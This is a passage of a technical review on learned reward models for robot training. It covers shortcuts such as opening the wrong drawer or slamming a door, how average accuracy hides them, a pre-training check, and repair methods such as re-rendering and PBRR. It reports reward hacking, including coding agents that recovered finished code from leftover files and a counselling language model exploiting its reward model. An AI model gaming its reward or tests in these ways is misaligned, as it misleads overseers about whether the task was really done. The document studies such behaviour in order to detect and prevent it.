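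Policies trained with the original Robometer succeeded on average in 40% of trials (24 of 60), while those trained with the adapted versions succeeded in 60% to 73.3% (36 to 44 of 60). Hand-guided failures gave the best average, but only eight trials separated the best and worst adapted versions, and each policy came from a single training run. It is therefore safer to conclude that all four sources helped than to rank them. A good part of the improvement must also come from the cups, where training on the original reward had lowered success from 45% to 5%. A person also told the program after each attempt whether it had succeeded, so the learned score wasn't the only signal.

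More failures did not always help. Ten policy attempts per task improved the reward model about as much as five hand-guided failures, but 20 made it worse than the original. Simulated failures helped up to ten per task, but the reward model did worse than the original with 25 to 30. Larger datasets also meant longer training, so Thiruvenkadam and colleagues can't tell whether the extra data or the extra training caused the decline. Textureless simulation worked as well as realistic images at five examples per task but not at ten.

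The researchers chose how many examples to use by scoring the reward models on 250 recorded attempts. These scores predicted the robot's later success only loosely: across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation was 0.40 for ranking attempts and 0.24 for detecting success, and neither was statistically significant. The scores did identify the one reward that failed badly.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that showing examples to a model without retraining it had almost no effect, whereas Tian and colleagues saw gains with the same prompting method. The studies used different language models (GPT-4o and GPT-5), and Tian and colleagues supplied rewards for every moment, while Thiruvenkadam and colleagues supplied one score per attempt. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

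#### A slam as a labelled failure

The simulated failures suggest a useful way to label a slam. The program divided each task into about five milestones, such as touching the object, gripping it securely and completing the task. It gave 0.2 for each milestone, but only if the robot had already reached all the earlier ones. For the door, the milestones could be touching the handle, gripping it, starting to move the door, bringing it near the frame, and shutting it. An arm that slams the door without touching the handle would get 0 even though the door is shut. A person labelling by eye might give the slam full marks unless they had the same rule in writing.

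The frames given to the reward model must then show the slam. Robometer's training used at most eight frames per recording. Spread evenly over 500 steps, they would be about 70 steps apart, so a slam that ends at step 20 would fall between a frame of the open door and a frame of the shut one. Trimming the recordings to the part where the door moves would solve this.

### Effort, reliability and what each form can expose

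The forms of feedback differ mainly in what people must notice, and in what can go wrong between their answer and the reward.

| Form | Effort | Main source of error | Shortcuts it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between clips | a few seconds for short clips | other features explain the choice equally well | those shown beside the intended behaviour |
| Reason | one more phrase, perhaps on a quarter of pairs | people name the outcome and leave out the manner | reliance on a feature that merely accompanied success |
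| Judgement on listed features | one more answer per feature, slower and more frustrating | the list is incomplete | those that show up in a listed feature |
| Free-form criteria | less time per label, more per pair | people overlook a problem or name it inconsistently | visible faults of manner, including unexpected ones |
| Correction | live supervision and control of the robot | the person changes several things at once | those slow enough to interrupt |
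| Labelled failure | from nearly free in simulation to a replay on the robot | staged failures differ from the robot's own | those someone staged or the policy has already produced |

The effort figures are only a rough guide because they come from different tasks and different people. The evidence is also uneven. Free-form criteria and labelled failures have improved real robots, and feature questions have improved simulated driving as judged by real people, but ReCouPLe has worked only with artificial reasons.

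For the door, a sensible start would be to show a few people 20 or 30 pairs of whole episodes and let them name their own criteria. If nobody mentions the handle or the noise of the impact, the designer must take these criteria from the written requirements. Next, people should compare slams with grasps and give a reason for each choice, because the reason can only concern how the task was done. A handful of slams labeled with low partial credit would be easy to produce in simulation. The designer should add them in small batches and check the reward model's scores after each batch, because extra failures quickly did harm in the study by Thiruvenkadam and colleagues.

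None of these forms of feedback can replace a missing force reading. A reward model that associates "it closed more softly" with a slow hand would also reward a robot that moves its hand slowly while leaning hard on the door. Adding the contact force to the model's input, and a sound or a coloured flash to the video on impact, would let the person's judgment and the model's reward depend on the same thing.

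## Testing a learned reward before and during policy training

A reward model can rank new clips accurately and still be a poor training signal for a policy. Accuracy is an average over existing attempts, while training pushes the policy toward whatever behaviour scores highest. A mistake about one kind of behaviour can therefore matter more than correct scores for all the others. This happened with the Reacher arm that learned to spin instead of reaching its target.

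Some evidence also supports accuracy tests. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on more and less accurate versions of a reward model. Across three simulated tasks, the reward model's accuracy on new attempts correlated with the policies' final performance at 0.83. A careful designer would also watch the success rate during training, but *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a shortcut that passes both tests.

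### Two reward models that score video

RoboReward and Robometer are vision-language models that score a video of a robot against a written instruction, so nobody has to write a new reward for each task.

RoboReward scores a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Public robot recordings show mostly successes, so Lee and colleagues created failure examples from them by pairing a video with a different instruction or cutting it short. When they used the larger version, RoboReward-8B, to train a real arm to pull out a drawer, the success rate rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person gave the rewards.

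In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings to predict the robot's progress at each frame, the probability that the task is complete, and which of two attempts went better. They found that another reward model, RoboReward, often gave top scores to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. To avoid this, they also trained Robometer on videos paired with the instruction for a different task, with the progress score set to zero. On one task with a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

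### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models did not receive.

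The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then gave it 5,040 practice attempts, with a reward at the end of each. The control runs rewarded true task completion, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened. Everything else stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward.

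| Reward used in training | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs. The success rate also rose, from about 17% to 27%, so someone watching only that rate would have concluded that training was working.

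Robometer's published training recipe had the same problem. It rewards progress throughout the attempt and counts the task as done once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 73% of the successes passed that threshold, but so did 89% of the wrong-drawer failures.

Using a second starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from identical starting conditions before and after training to find out where the new failures came from. Across five runs, of the attempts that had first failed in some other way, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 attempts went from success to wrong-drawer failure, and 50 went the other way. The shortcut mostly replaced ordinary failures, so it didn't lower the success rate.

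The result carried over to a physical arm. Without further training, policies from three runs per reward made 120 attempts on a matching cabinet. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. The two rewards differed by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. Success rose under both rewards, to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion.

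### How a good average hid the problem

A common measure of a reward model is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Robometer scored 0.850 overall on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when the failures were limited to wrong-drawer ones, which is little better than guessing.

The overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for each kind of failure. The 512 attempts included 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures, and against the others Robometer scored 0.914:

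$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 = 0.850.$$

In most failures the arm achieved very little, which makes them easy to score. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

Accuracy in the RoboReward study is the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one, so it can hide a rare mistake in the same way. The 0.83 correlation may well be right, but it relates accuracy only to how often the trained policies completed the task, not to what they did in failed attempts.

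Luo and colleagues also rescored recorded attempts after changing only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt averaged below 0.02, so Robometer's scores depend on the type of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer, which were failures under the original instruction, averaged 0.60. The scores reflected whether a drawer had been opened, but hardly depended on which drawer the instruction named. Training on videos paired with unrelated instructions probably doesn't teach the model that distinction. The researchers recommend training on examples of the same action applied to another object in the scene.

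### Which outcomes become more common

A simple model of training explains why the wrong drawer became more common although it scored no higher than success. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy. If outcome c has share p⁰ at the start and share p after training, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_c p_c r_c - \beta \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{p^0_c}.$$

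The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The shares must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't help, so r − β log(p/p⁰) has to be equal for all outcomes. Solving for p gives

$$p_c = \frac{p^0_c\, e^{r_c/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k p^0_k\, e^{r_k/\beta}.$$

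Each outcome's share is multiplied by exp(r/β), and dividing by Z makes the new shares add up to 1.

Take the drawer policy's starting shares, with illustrative rewards of 0.6 for success, 0.55 for the wrong drawer and 0.2 for other failures, and let β be 0.5:

| Outcome | Starting share | exp(reward/β) | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 3.32 | 0.571 | 28% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 3.00 | 0.424 | 21% |
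| Other failure | 68.7% | 1.49 | 1.025 | 51% |

Success and the shortcut both become more common, while the other failures become less common. An outcome becomes more common whenever exp(r/β) is larger than Z, which here means a reward above 0.35. As the penalty gets stronger, this threshold falls toward 0.32, the average reward of the starting policy's attempts. A shortcut therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it competes with, even if success scores higher.

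Weakening the penalty shows the effect of further training. The next table also includes a case with the two rewards swapped, so that the wrong drawer earns 0.6 and success earns 0.55.

| β | Success, when success scores higher | Wrong drawer | Success, when the wrong drawer scores higher | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 21% | 26% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
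| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

If success scores slightly higher than the shortcut, the shortcut becomes more common at first and declines only once few other failures are left for it to replace. If the shortcut scores higher, the success rate still more than doubles before it collapses. A rising success rate early in training therefore doesn't show which of the two scores higher.

Luo and colleagues saw the collapse in a smaller experiment, where training was limited to selecting among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that the policy turned into movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

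The example gives every attempt with the same outcome the same reward. Real scores vary, so the exact formula uses the average of exp(r/β) within each outcome. The main drawer runs also limited the size of each update instead of penalising total distance from the starting policy, and they could produce movements the starting policy never made. The formula's predictions were still fairly close. Given the size of the reward gain, it predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures for Robometer. Over eight runs, the measured changes were 10.0 and 10.2.

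### A check that needs only the starting policy

Because the rule depends only on the starting policy's attempts, a designer can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions, which took 120 to 512 attempts in these studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a known shortcut or another failure. A simulator can often do this, and on a real robot a person can watch the videos.
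3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the shortcut's average score with the average of the attempts it could replace. If the shortcut scores higher, expect training to make it more common.

On the drawer task, a policy could open the wrong drawer instead of making any other attempt, so the check compares the average reward for wrong-drawer failures with the average for all attempts. Both Robometer and RoboReward-8B fail because they score wrong-drawer failures above the overall average. Robometer averaged 0.61 for these failures and 0.32 overall, while RoboReward-8B, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.95 and 0.79.

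A stacking task shows why the choice of comparison matters. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a second cube, nearly identical in color, where it was. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the wrong cube. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks whose cube came from one of the two positions, whether or not it was the right cube.

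With the wrong cube in the favoured position, the learned reward averaged 0.67 for wrong stacks and 0.55 for correct ones. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and correct ones 0.73, so the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would not increase, and they fell from 18% to zero. If the researchers had instead compared the wrong stacks' 0.52 with the average for all attempts, 0.34, they would have wrongly predicted an increase.

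The check correctly predicted the result in all nine studies that trained the full policy, seven of them beforehand. It also worked better than testing whether the reward model ranks successes above the shortcut. Across the Robometer drawer runs in the smaller experiment, the gap between the shortcut's score and the overall average had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in wrong-drawer failures, compared with 0.10 for the ranking measure.

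The check can find only a shortcut that someone has named and that the starting policy already takes. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts has a 30% chance of never appearing in 120 attempts. The result also applies only to the policy and reward model tested. PEBBLE refits its reward model after every feedback session, so a designer using it would have to repeat the check with the current policy and scores.

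The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, one of them repeated on a real robot arm, and all the rewards stayed fixed during training. This justifies using a few hundred attempts for the check, but passing it doesn't make a reward safe.

### Scoring the scene without the shortcut

Luo and colleagues propose a fix that removes the wrong drawer's effect on the score. After each attempt, the program restores the simulator's record of the scene at each of the eight frames that Robometer receives. It moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, renders the frames again, and scores the new frames instead. If the arm pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm beside a closed middle drawer and an upper drawer in its original position.

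This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61, so the reward passed the check. In training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with true completion. On the physical arm, 10.8% of attempts opened the wrong drawer, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

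Two controls help explain why it worked. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the second rendering did not cause the improvement. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in nearly all its successes, so the rule gave those no reward either.

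Subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction did not help either, because the difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes. A separate classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts at this task raised success from the second starting policy by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the classifier's score by that of Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, brought no further gain.

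Re-rendering needs a simulator and a list of the objects that should stay in place, but no labels. It works for policies trained in simulation, including those that will later run on a real arm, but not for policies trained on the arm itself.

### What a penalty for leaving the starting policy can do

Designers often add such a penalty to keep a policy away from behaviour that the reward model has never scored. If the starting policy never takes a shortcut, then under the formula the trained policy never takes it either, because the formula multiplies the shortcut's starting share, which is zero. This could protect a robot that has learned from demonstrations to close the door by the handle. It offers little protection to a policy that starts with random movements, since nobody would want the policy to stay close to those.

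Once the shortcut appears in the starting policy, the penalty mainly changes how fast it grows. Luo and colleagues measured the distance from the second starting policy at four points in Robometer training:

| Training round | Distance from start (nats per decision) | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
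| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Stopping at round 20 would have avoided about half of the new wrong-drawer failures but given up more than half of the new successes. Distance from the starting policy is also a poor warning sign for these failures. Among runs from the first starting policy, wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.2 points in Robometer runs, which ended 2.46 nats away, and by 1.9 points in true-completion runs, which ended 2.33 nats away.

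The run in which wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 included an explicit penalty, with a weight of 0.04, for moving away from the starting policy. A heavier weight would have slowed the rise in failures, but also any learning of the task.

The table also shows why monitoring during training is a weak substitute for testing the reward beforehand. With 512 test attempts, a failure rate near 17% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the increases at rounds 10 and 20 would be hard to tell from chance. By the time the shortcut is plainly visible, the policy has already used it hundreds of times during training.

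### Applying the rule to a slammed door

In the drawer task, the shortcut did not complete the task, so the simulator could distinguish it from success. Slamming a door passes a test that checks only the outcome, because the door ends up closed. The labels would group slamming with careful closing, and a control trained on true completion would also reward it.

Something similar happened in the drawer task. Some attempts counted as successes even though they pulled out the upper drawer as well as opening the middle one. These attempts made up 5.1 of the 10.0 points of added success over eight Robometer runs, and 3.7 of the 14.5 points over eight runs that used true completion as the reward. Even a perfectly accurate reward for the outcome made careless successes more common, because it didn't penalize them.

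We can apply the same formula to the earlier Door Close totals. Dividing them by the maximum of 5,000 gives 0.97 for a slam, 0.86 for a careful closing and 0.10 for a miss. Suppose a policy learned from demonstrations slams the door in 5% of attempts, closes it carefully in 30% and leaves it open in the rest.

| β | Reported success | Careful closing | Slam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 35% | 30% | 5% |
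| 0.5 | 72% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 66% | 34% |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | 2% | 98% |

The success rate stops changing when slams begin to take over. After that, slams replace only careful closings, and a reward difference of 0.11 is enough for them to replace nearly all of those.

For the check to work here, the designer has to separate successful closings by how the door was closed, using measures such as contact force and door speed, and treat slams as their own outcome. The designer should then compare the learned reward for slams with the reward for all attempts, which predicts whether slams will increase early in training, and with the reward for careful closings, which predicts which of the two will dominate later.

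The rewritten reward that records whether the gripper held the handle gives a slam 1,500 points, or 0.30. This starting policy averages 0.34, so slams should decline from the start. If the policy closed the door carefully in only 10% of attempts and left it open in 85%, it would average 0.19 under the same reward. Slams would then become more common until careful closings raised the average above 0.30, and a designer might wrongly blame the new reward for the increase.

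Re-rendering the frames with every other object back in place wouldn't remove the score for slamming the door, because the door is the object the instruction names and the frames would still show it shut.

### Reward models built to resist exploitation

Two reward models from 2026 try to withhold reward from behaviour that only looks like progress.

#### RARM

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single video of a successful attempt. A network trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles compares the robot's latest few frames with every short clip of that reference video and finds the best match. The position of the match in the video is used to estimate progress. The robot earns 1 point when the estimate exceeds its previous highest value and the match is good enough, and nothing otherwise.

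The program sets the threshold for a good match by comparing the reference with itself. Each clip's threshold is 0.5 below its best score against the reference, so a distinctive movement has to match more closely than an uneventful one.

Yang and colleagues compared the total rewards that several reward models gave to a failed and a successful attempt at folding clothes. They applied the same rule to each model, one point per new high. The failure earned half as much as the success with RARM, 0.88 times as much with Robometer, and about 1.89 times as much with RARM's confidence test removed. The comparison clearly shows the effect of the confidence test, but because it illustrates selected attempts, it provides little evidence of how often other failures would earn high rewards.

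The evidence from training on a real robot is broader. After 90 practice attempts per task, the successes out of 30 were:

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand an object from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The drawer counted as open only if the gripper was still attached to the handle at the end, so this is one of the few success tests here that also check how the task was done. But a drawer is hard to open without its handle, so the policy had little incentive to open it another way.

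In the simulated experiments, the policies received a reward of 5 for true success in addition to each model's score. These results therefore don't show what a policy would do if it were trained on the learned reward alone.

As a side effect, RARM's scoring can favor closing the door carefully over slamming it. It gives one point for each new high, however large the jump. If the reference shows a careful closing, an arm that follows it can earn a point at many stages, while a slam that jumps straight to a shut door may earn only one. This advantage depends on what the camera can capture, and Yang and colleagues warn that small changes in contact, grasp stability and force can be hard to see in ordinary video.

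#### Dream2Reward

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, score movement instead of position. Their model learns from successful demonstrations by people and robots. Given the instruction and the last few camera images, it predicts how an encoded version of the scene should change over the next half-second. The reward then depends on how well the actual change agrees with the prediction in direction and size. Let a be the agreement in direction, from −1 to 1, and let m be the agreement in size:

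$$m = \exp\left(-\left|\log\frac{\text{predicted size}}{\text{actual size}}\right|\right), \qquad r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1 - m).$$

A change in exactly the right direction and of the right size earns 1. If the change is four times the right size, m is 0.25 and the reward is 0.25 − 0.225, or 0.025. A slam that changed the encoded scene four times as fast as a normal closing would therefore earn almost nothing while the door was moving. But the sizes are measured on encoded images, so they may not closely match the door's speed. Once the door is shut and the arm is still, there is no fast movement left to penalise.

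In tests similar to the Door Close task, Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch in simulation to close a drawer and a microwave, using true success only to evaluate them. Policies trained with Dream2Reward succeeded almost every time on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine, an earlier progress-based model, solved neither.

The researchers measured reward hacking on the microwave task by rescaling each model's reward to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting the success rate, averaged over the last quarter of training checkpoints. The gap was 0.001 for Dream2Reward and 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine. Among the fifth of checkpoints with the highest learned reward, the true success rate was 100% for Dream2Reward and 0.5% for Robo-Dopamine. The researchers did not rerun Robometer, so this comparison doesn't show that Dream2Reward resists exploitation better than Robometer does.

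A real-robot experiment compared three reward models, Dream2Reward, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, by using each to score the same fixed set of recordings and then training a policy on the scores. Across four tasks, the policies succeeded in 69 of 200 trials with Dream2Reward, 56 with Robometer and 45 with Robo-Dopamine, compared with 34 for the original policy. Dream2Reward's lead over Robometer could be due to chance.

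Neither model has been tested on the case that Robometer failed, in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong one of two similar objects. Dream2Reward gave lower scores to successful videos paired with a mismatched instruction, but its tasks (putting a cucumber on a plate, putting a package in a bag) are probably much easier to tell apart than two drawers.

The microwave result also doesn't show how gently the policies closed the door, because the gap compares the learned reward with the success rate. If every policy had slammed the door and earned full reward, the gap would still have been close to zero. Recording the door's speed as it closed would have shown whether the penalty for oversized movements also discourages slamming.

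## Repairing the reward after a shortcut has appeared

When a trained robot slams the door, it helps to know first how much of its success comes from slamming. A designer needs to know how common the shortcut is among all attempts and among rewarded ones. *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training software agents on several kinds of task at once, reports that in one early run, agents recovered the finished code from leftover files in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure matters more because training reinforces the rewarded attempts.

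The developers removed the leaked files and protected the test files from tampering, so they could leave the reward unchanged. The equivalent for the door would be a latch that keeps it shut until someone turns the handle. If the real door has no latch, the designer has to repair the reward.

### Finding the fault

The written reward, the labels and the reward model can each be responsible. The designer can take a recorded slam and a recorded careful closing and test each suspect on that pair:

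| Suspect | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | add up its total for both episodes | the slam scores higher, and this reward trained the policy or labelled the clips |
| Labels | show the old slam comparisons again to someone who has the written requirements and a clear view of the gripper | the new answers favour the grasp where the old ones favoured the slam or called a tie |
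| Reward model's generalisation | compare its totals for the two episodes with the checked labels | the labels favour the grasp, or never covered a slam, but the model scores the slam higher |

On Door Close, the written reward fails its test immediately, and a scripted teacher that uses it produces labels with the same fault. In the human runs, the labels would be the first thing to check.

A label that favours the slam may be a mistake or a sincere preference. People usually correct a mistake when they see the pair again. If they give the same answer while looking at the requirements, they disagree with the designer about the task, and collecting more labels from them won't help.

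If the reward model is at fault, the designer can add a few correct comparisons between slams and grasps, refit the model and test it on slams that weren't in its training data. If the model still scores these slams above grasps, it probably lacks an input, such as the record of how the door closed. If all three possible causes are ruled out and the grasp scores higher everywhere, the robot slams because it found slamming first. It then needs demonstrations or more varied practice, not a new reward.

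### Feedback while training continues

Lee and colleagues demonstrated live feedback as a protection against shortcuts when they introduced PEBBLE in 2021. Their example was the Walker that used only one leg. They trained a second Walker on their own choices, which took them no more than an hour to give, and it used both legs. The published evidence is five frames of each gait, which shows that the remedy can work but not how reliably. It also shows prevention more than repair, because the second Walker did not have to unlearn the first one's gait.

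For the door, PEBBLE's ordinary loop would also repair the reward, because once slams appear in the clips, people can choose grasps over them. But if the robot always slams, there are no grasps to choose.

Demonstrations can supply the missing preference labels. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) paired clips of the early policy with random clips of an expert's play, and the program automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. In the game Private Eye, learning from preferences seriously hurt performance unless the program added these labels. A designer could pair recorded slams with demonstrated closings in the same way. The rule is too crude for other clips, because it also marks down anything the robot does better than the demonstrator.

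#### What happens when the feedback stops

A frozen reward model can't account for behaviour that appears later. In the classic example, a Pong player learned from early comparisons to rally endlessly. A recent experiment with language models shows that even a well-targeted round of extra labels may not be enough to repair the reward.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reply as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The learned reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

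The researchers then created about 15,000 comparisons targeting the shortcuts they had found, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. A policy trained with the new model also exploited it, mostly in different ways. Accuracy on test comparisons was almost the same for the two reward models (78.5% and 78.6%) and did not reveal either problem.

Adding penalties during training worked better. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 recent replies and could propose a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. The reward became

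$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x, y),$$

where h_j is 1 if reply y to prompt x shows habit j and 0 otherwise, and λ was 0.5. The benchmark score then peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared, which is also true of live feedback from people. *One Bias After Another* supports the more general worry: five high-quality language reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three.

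### Training a fresh policy on the finished reward

A robot can behave well at the end of live training even if its reward model is flawed, because the policy and the reward model developed together and people corrected the model whenever the policy went wrong. To test the reward model alone, the designer can freeze it, train a new policy from random starting weights, and observe how that policy behaves. Ibarz and colleagues tried this briefly before McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made it the main subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

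One experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Each setting had ten learned rewards, with five new policies trained on each. Training the original policies for longer improved them but made the new policies worse.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the reason lies in the comparisons. With 8 million steps, the original policy was already good when most of the clips were recorded, so nearly all of them showed fast running. The reward model learned to rank good runs but had little information about the stages between flailing and running, which a new policy has to pass through. The effect did not clearly appear in their small grid tasks.

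One of those grids, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, shows a second cause. The original policies mostly stayed in the inner room, so few comparisons covered the outer one, and the reward model sometimes gave a square there a high score for no reason. A new policy could find that square and stay on it. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original, probably because the networks rarely made the same mistake. The original policies performed about the same either way, so only training new policies revealed the difference.

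McKinney and colleagues accept that someone who needs only one working policy can keep it and discard the reward. In the door task, the test matters if the designer plans to reuse the reward on another arm or with a better training algorithm. The relevant measure is again the number of handle closings, not the success rate.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in October 2025 and later revised, is a method for designers whose written reward is mostly right. It keeps that reward and adds a correction g learned from comparisons between episodes, as residual reward models do. It differs from them in which episodes it compares and how it fits the correction.

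1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the written one.
2. Record k episodes from this policy and k from a fixed reference policy, such as an older controller or one that imitates a few demonstrations.
3. Ask for a choice on every pair that matches one episode from each, which makes k² comparisons.
4. Fit a new correction to all the comparisons collected so far, and return to the first step.

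The reference policy can perform poorly as long as it behaves differently from the policy being trained, so that people aren't choosing between two versions of the same shortcut.

#### Fitting the correction

If the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction can lower the loser's reward or raise the winner's. The Bradley-Terry loss treats both repairs alike. PBRR adds two terms that favour lowering the loser's:

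$$\mathcal L(g) = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{ranked right}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{ranked wrong}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{win}})^2\right].$$

Here g(τ) is the total correction over an episode. The first term is the usual loss on the choices. The second term keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the written reward already ranks as people do. The third term applies to pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. It keeps the correction near zero on the preferred episode, so most of the change has to fall on the other episode. Both weights are 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so they shrink as comparisons accumulate.

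This suits a written reward that overvalues some behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe is the problem in most known cases of reward hacking. When they left out the two extra terms, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did. On the tomato task, the robot then copied the reference policy's route and ignored the tomatoes elsewhere.

#### What the theorems guarantee

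The first guarantee limits regret, the reward lost by not using the best policy. Over T rounds, total regret grows no faster than about √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that an episode's true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. It applies to a version of PBRR that can switch to comparing the two policies it is least certain about, but the main experiments left this switch off, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

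A second theorem covers the version without the switch. If the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This holds because the unchanged policy is best under the repaired reward, and people compared its episodes with the reference policy's in the previous round. If the repaired reward matches all of those choices, no reference episode can be truly better than any of the policy's own.

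The theorem assumes that the choices are error-free, cover every episode either policy can produce, and reflect how far each episode falls short of the best possible behaviour. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing. If the reference policy is poor, a policy that is "at least as good" can still be poor.

#### Results

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the same four tasks on which the residual model did poorly.

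| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Resulting shortcut | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown rules | leaves out political cost | strict lockdown with few infections | imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | puts the cost of treatment first | saves money at the patient's expense | imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | rewards average speed | automated cars block the on-ramp | imitates a few human-like drives | 361 |
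| Tomato watering | counts the sprinkler as watering | the robot stays at the sprinkler | waters three of the nine tomatoes | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR's policies earned substantially more true reward than policies whose reward was learned from scratch, using comparisons alone. The exception was the traffic task, where the two methods were level. Two rounds took 722 comparisons for the tomato task, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for lockdowns. Both methods had the reference policy's episodes, so PBRR's advantage wasn't simply access to better examples. Learning from scratch sometimes caught up later, but its performance rose and fell as new comparisons arrived, and a designer without the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

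Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later extended the comparison to nine runs per method. PBRR was significantly better than every rival in at least one round on three tasks, but again not on traffic. No rival was significantly better than PBRR after the first round.

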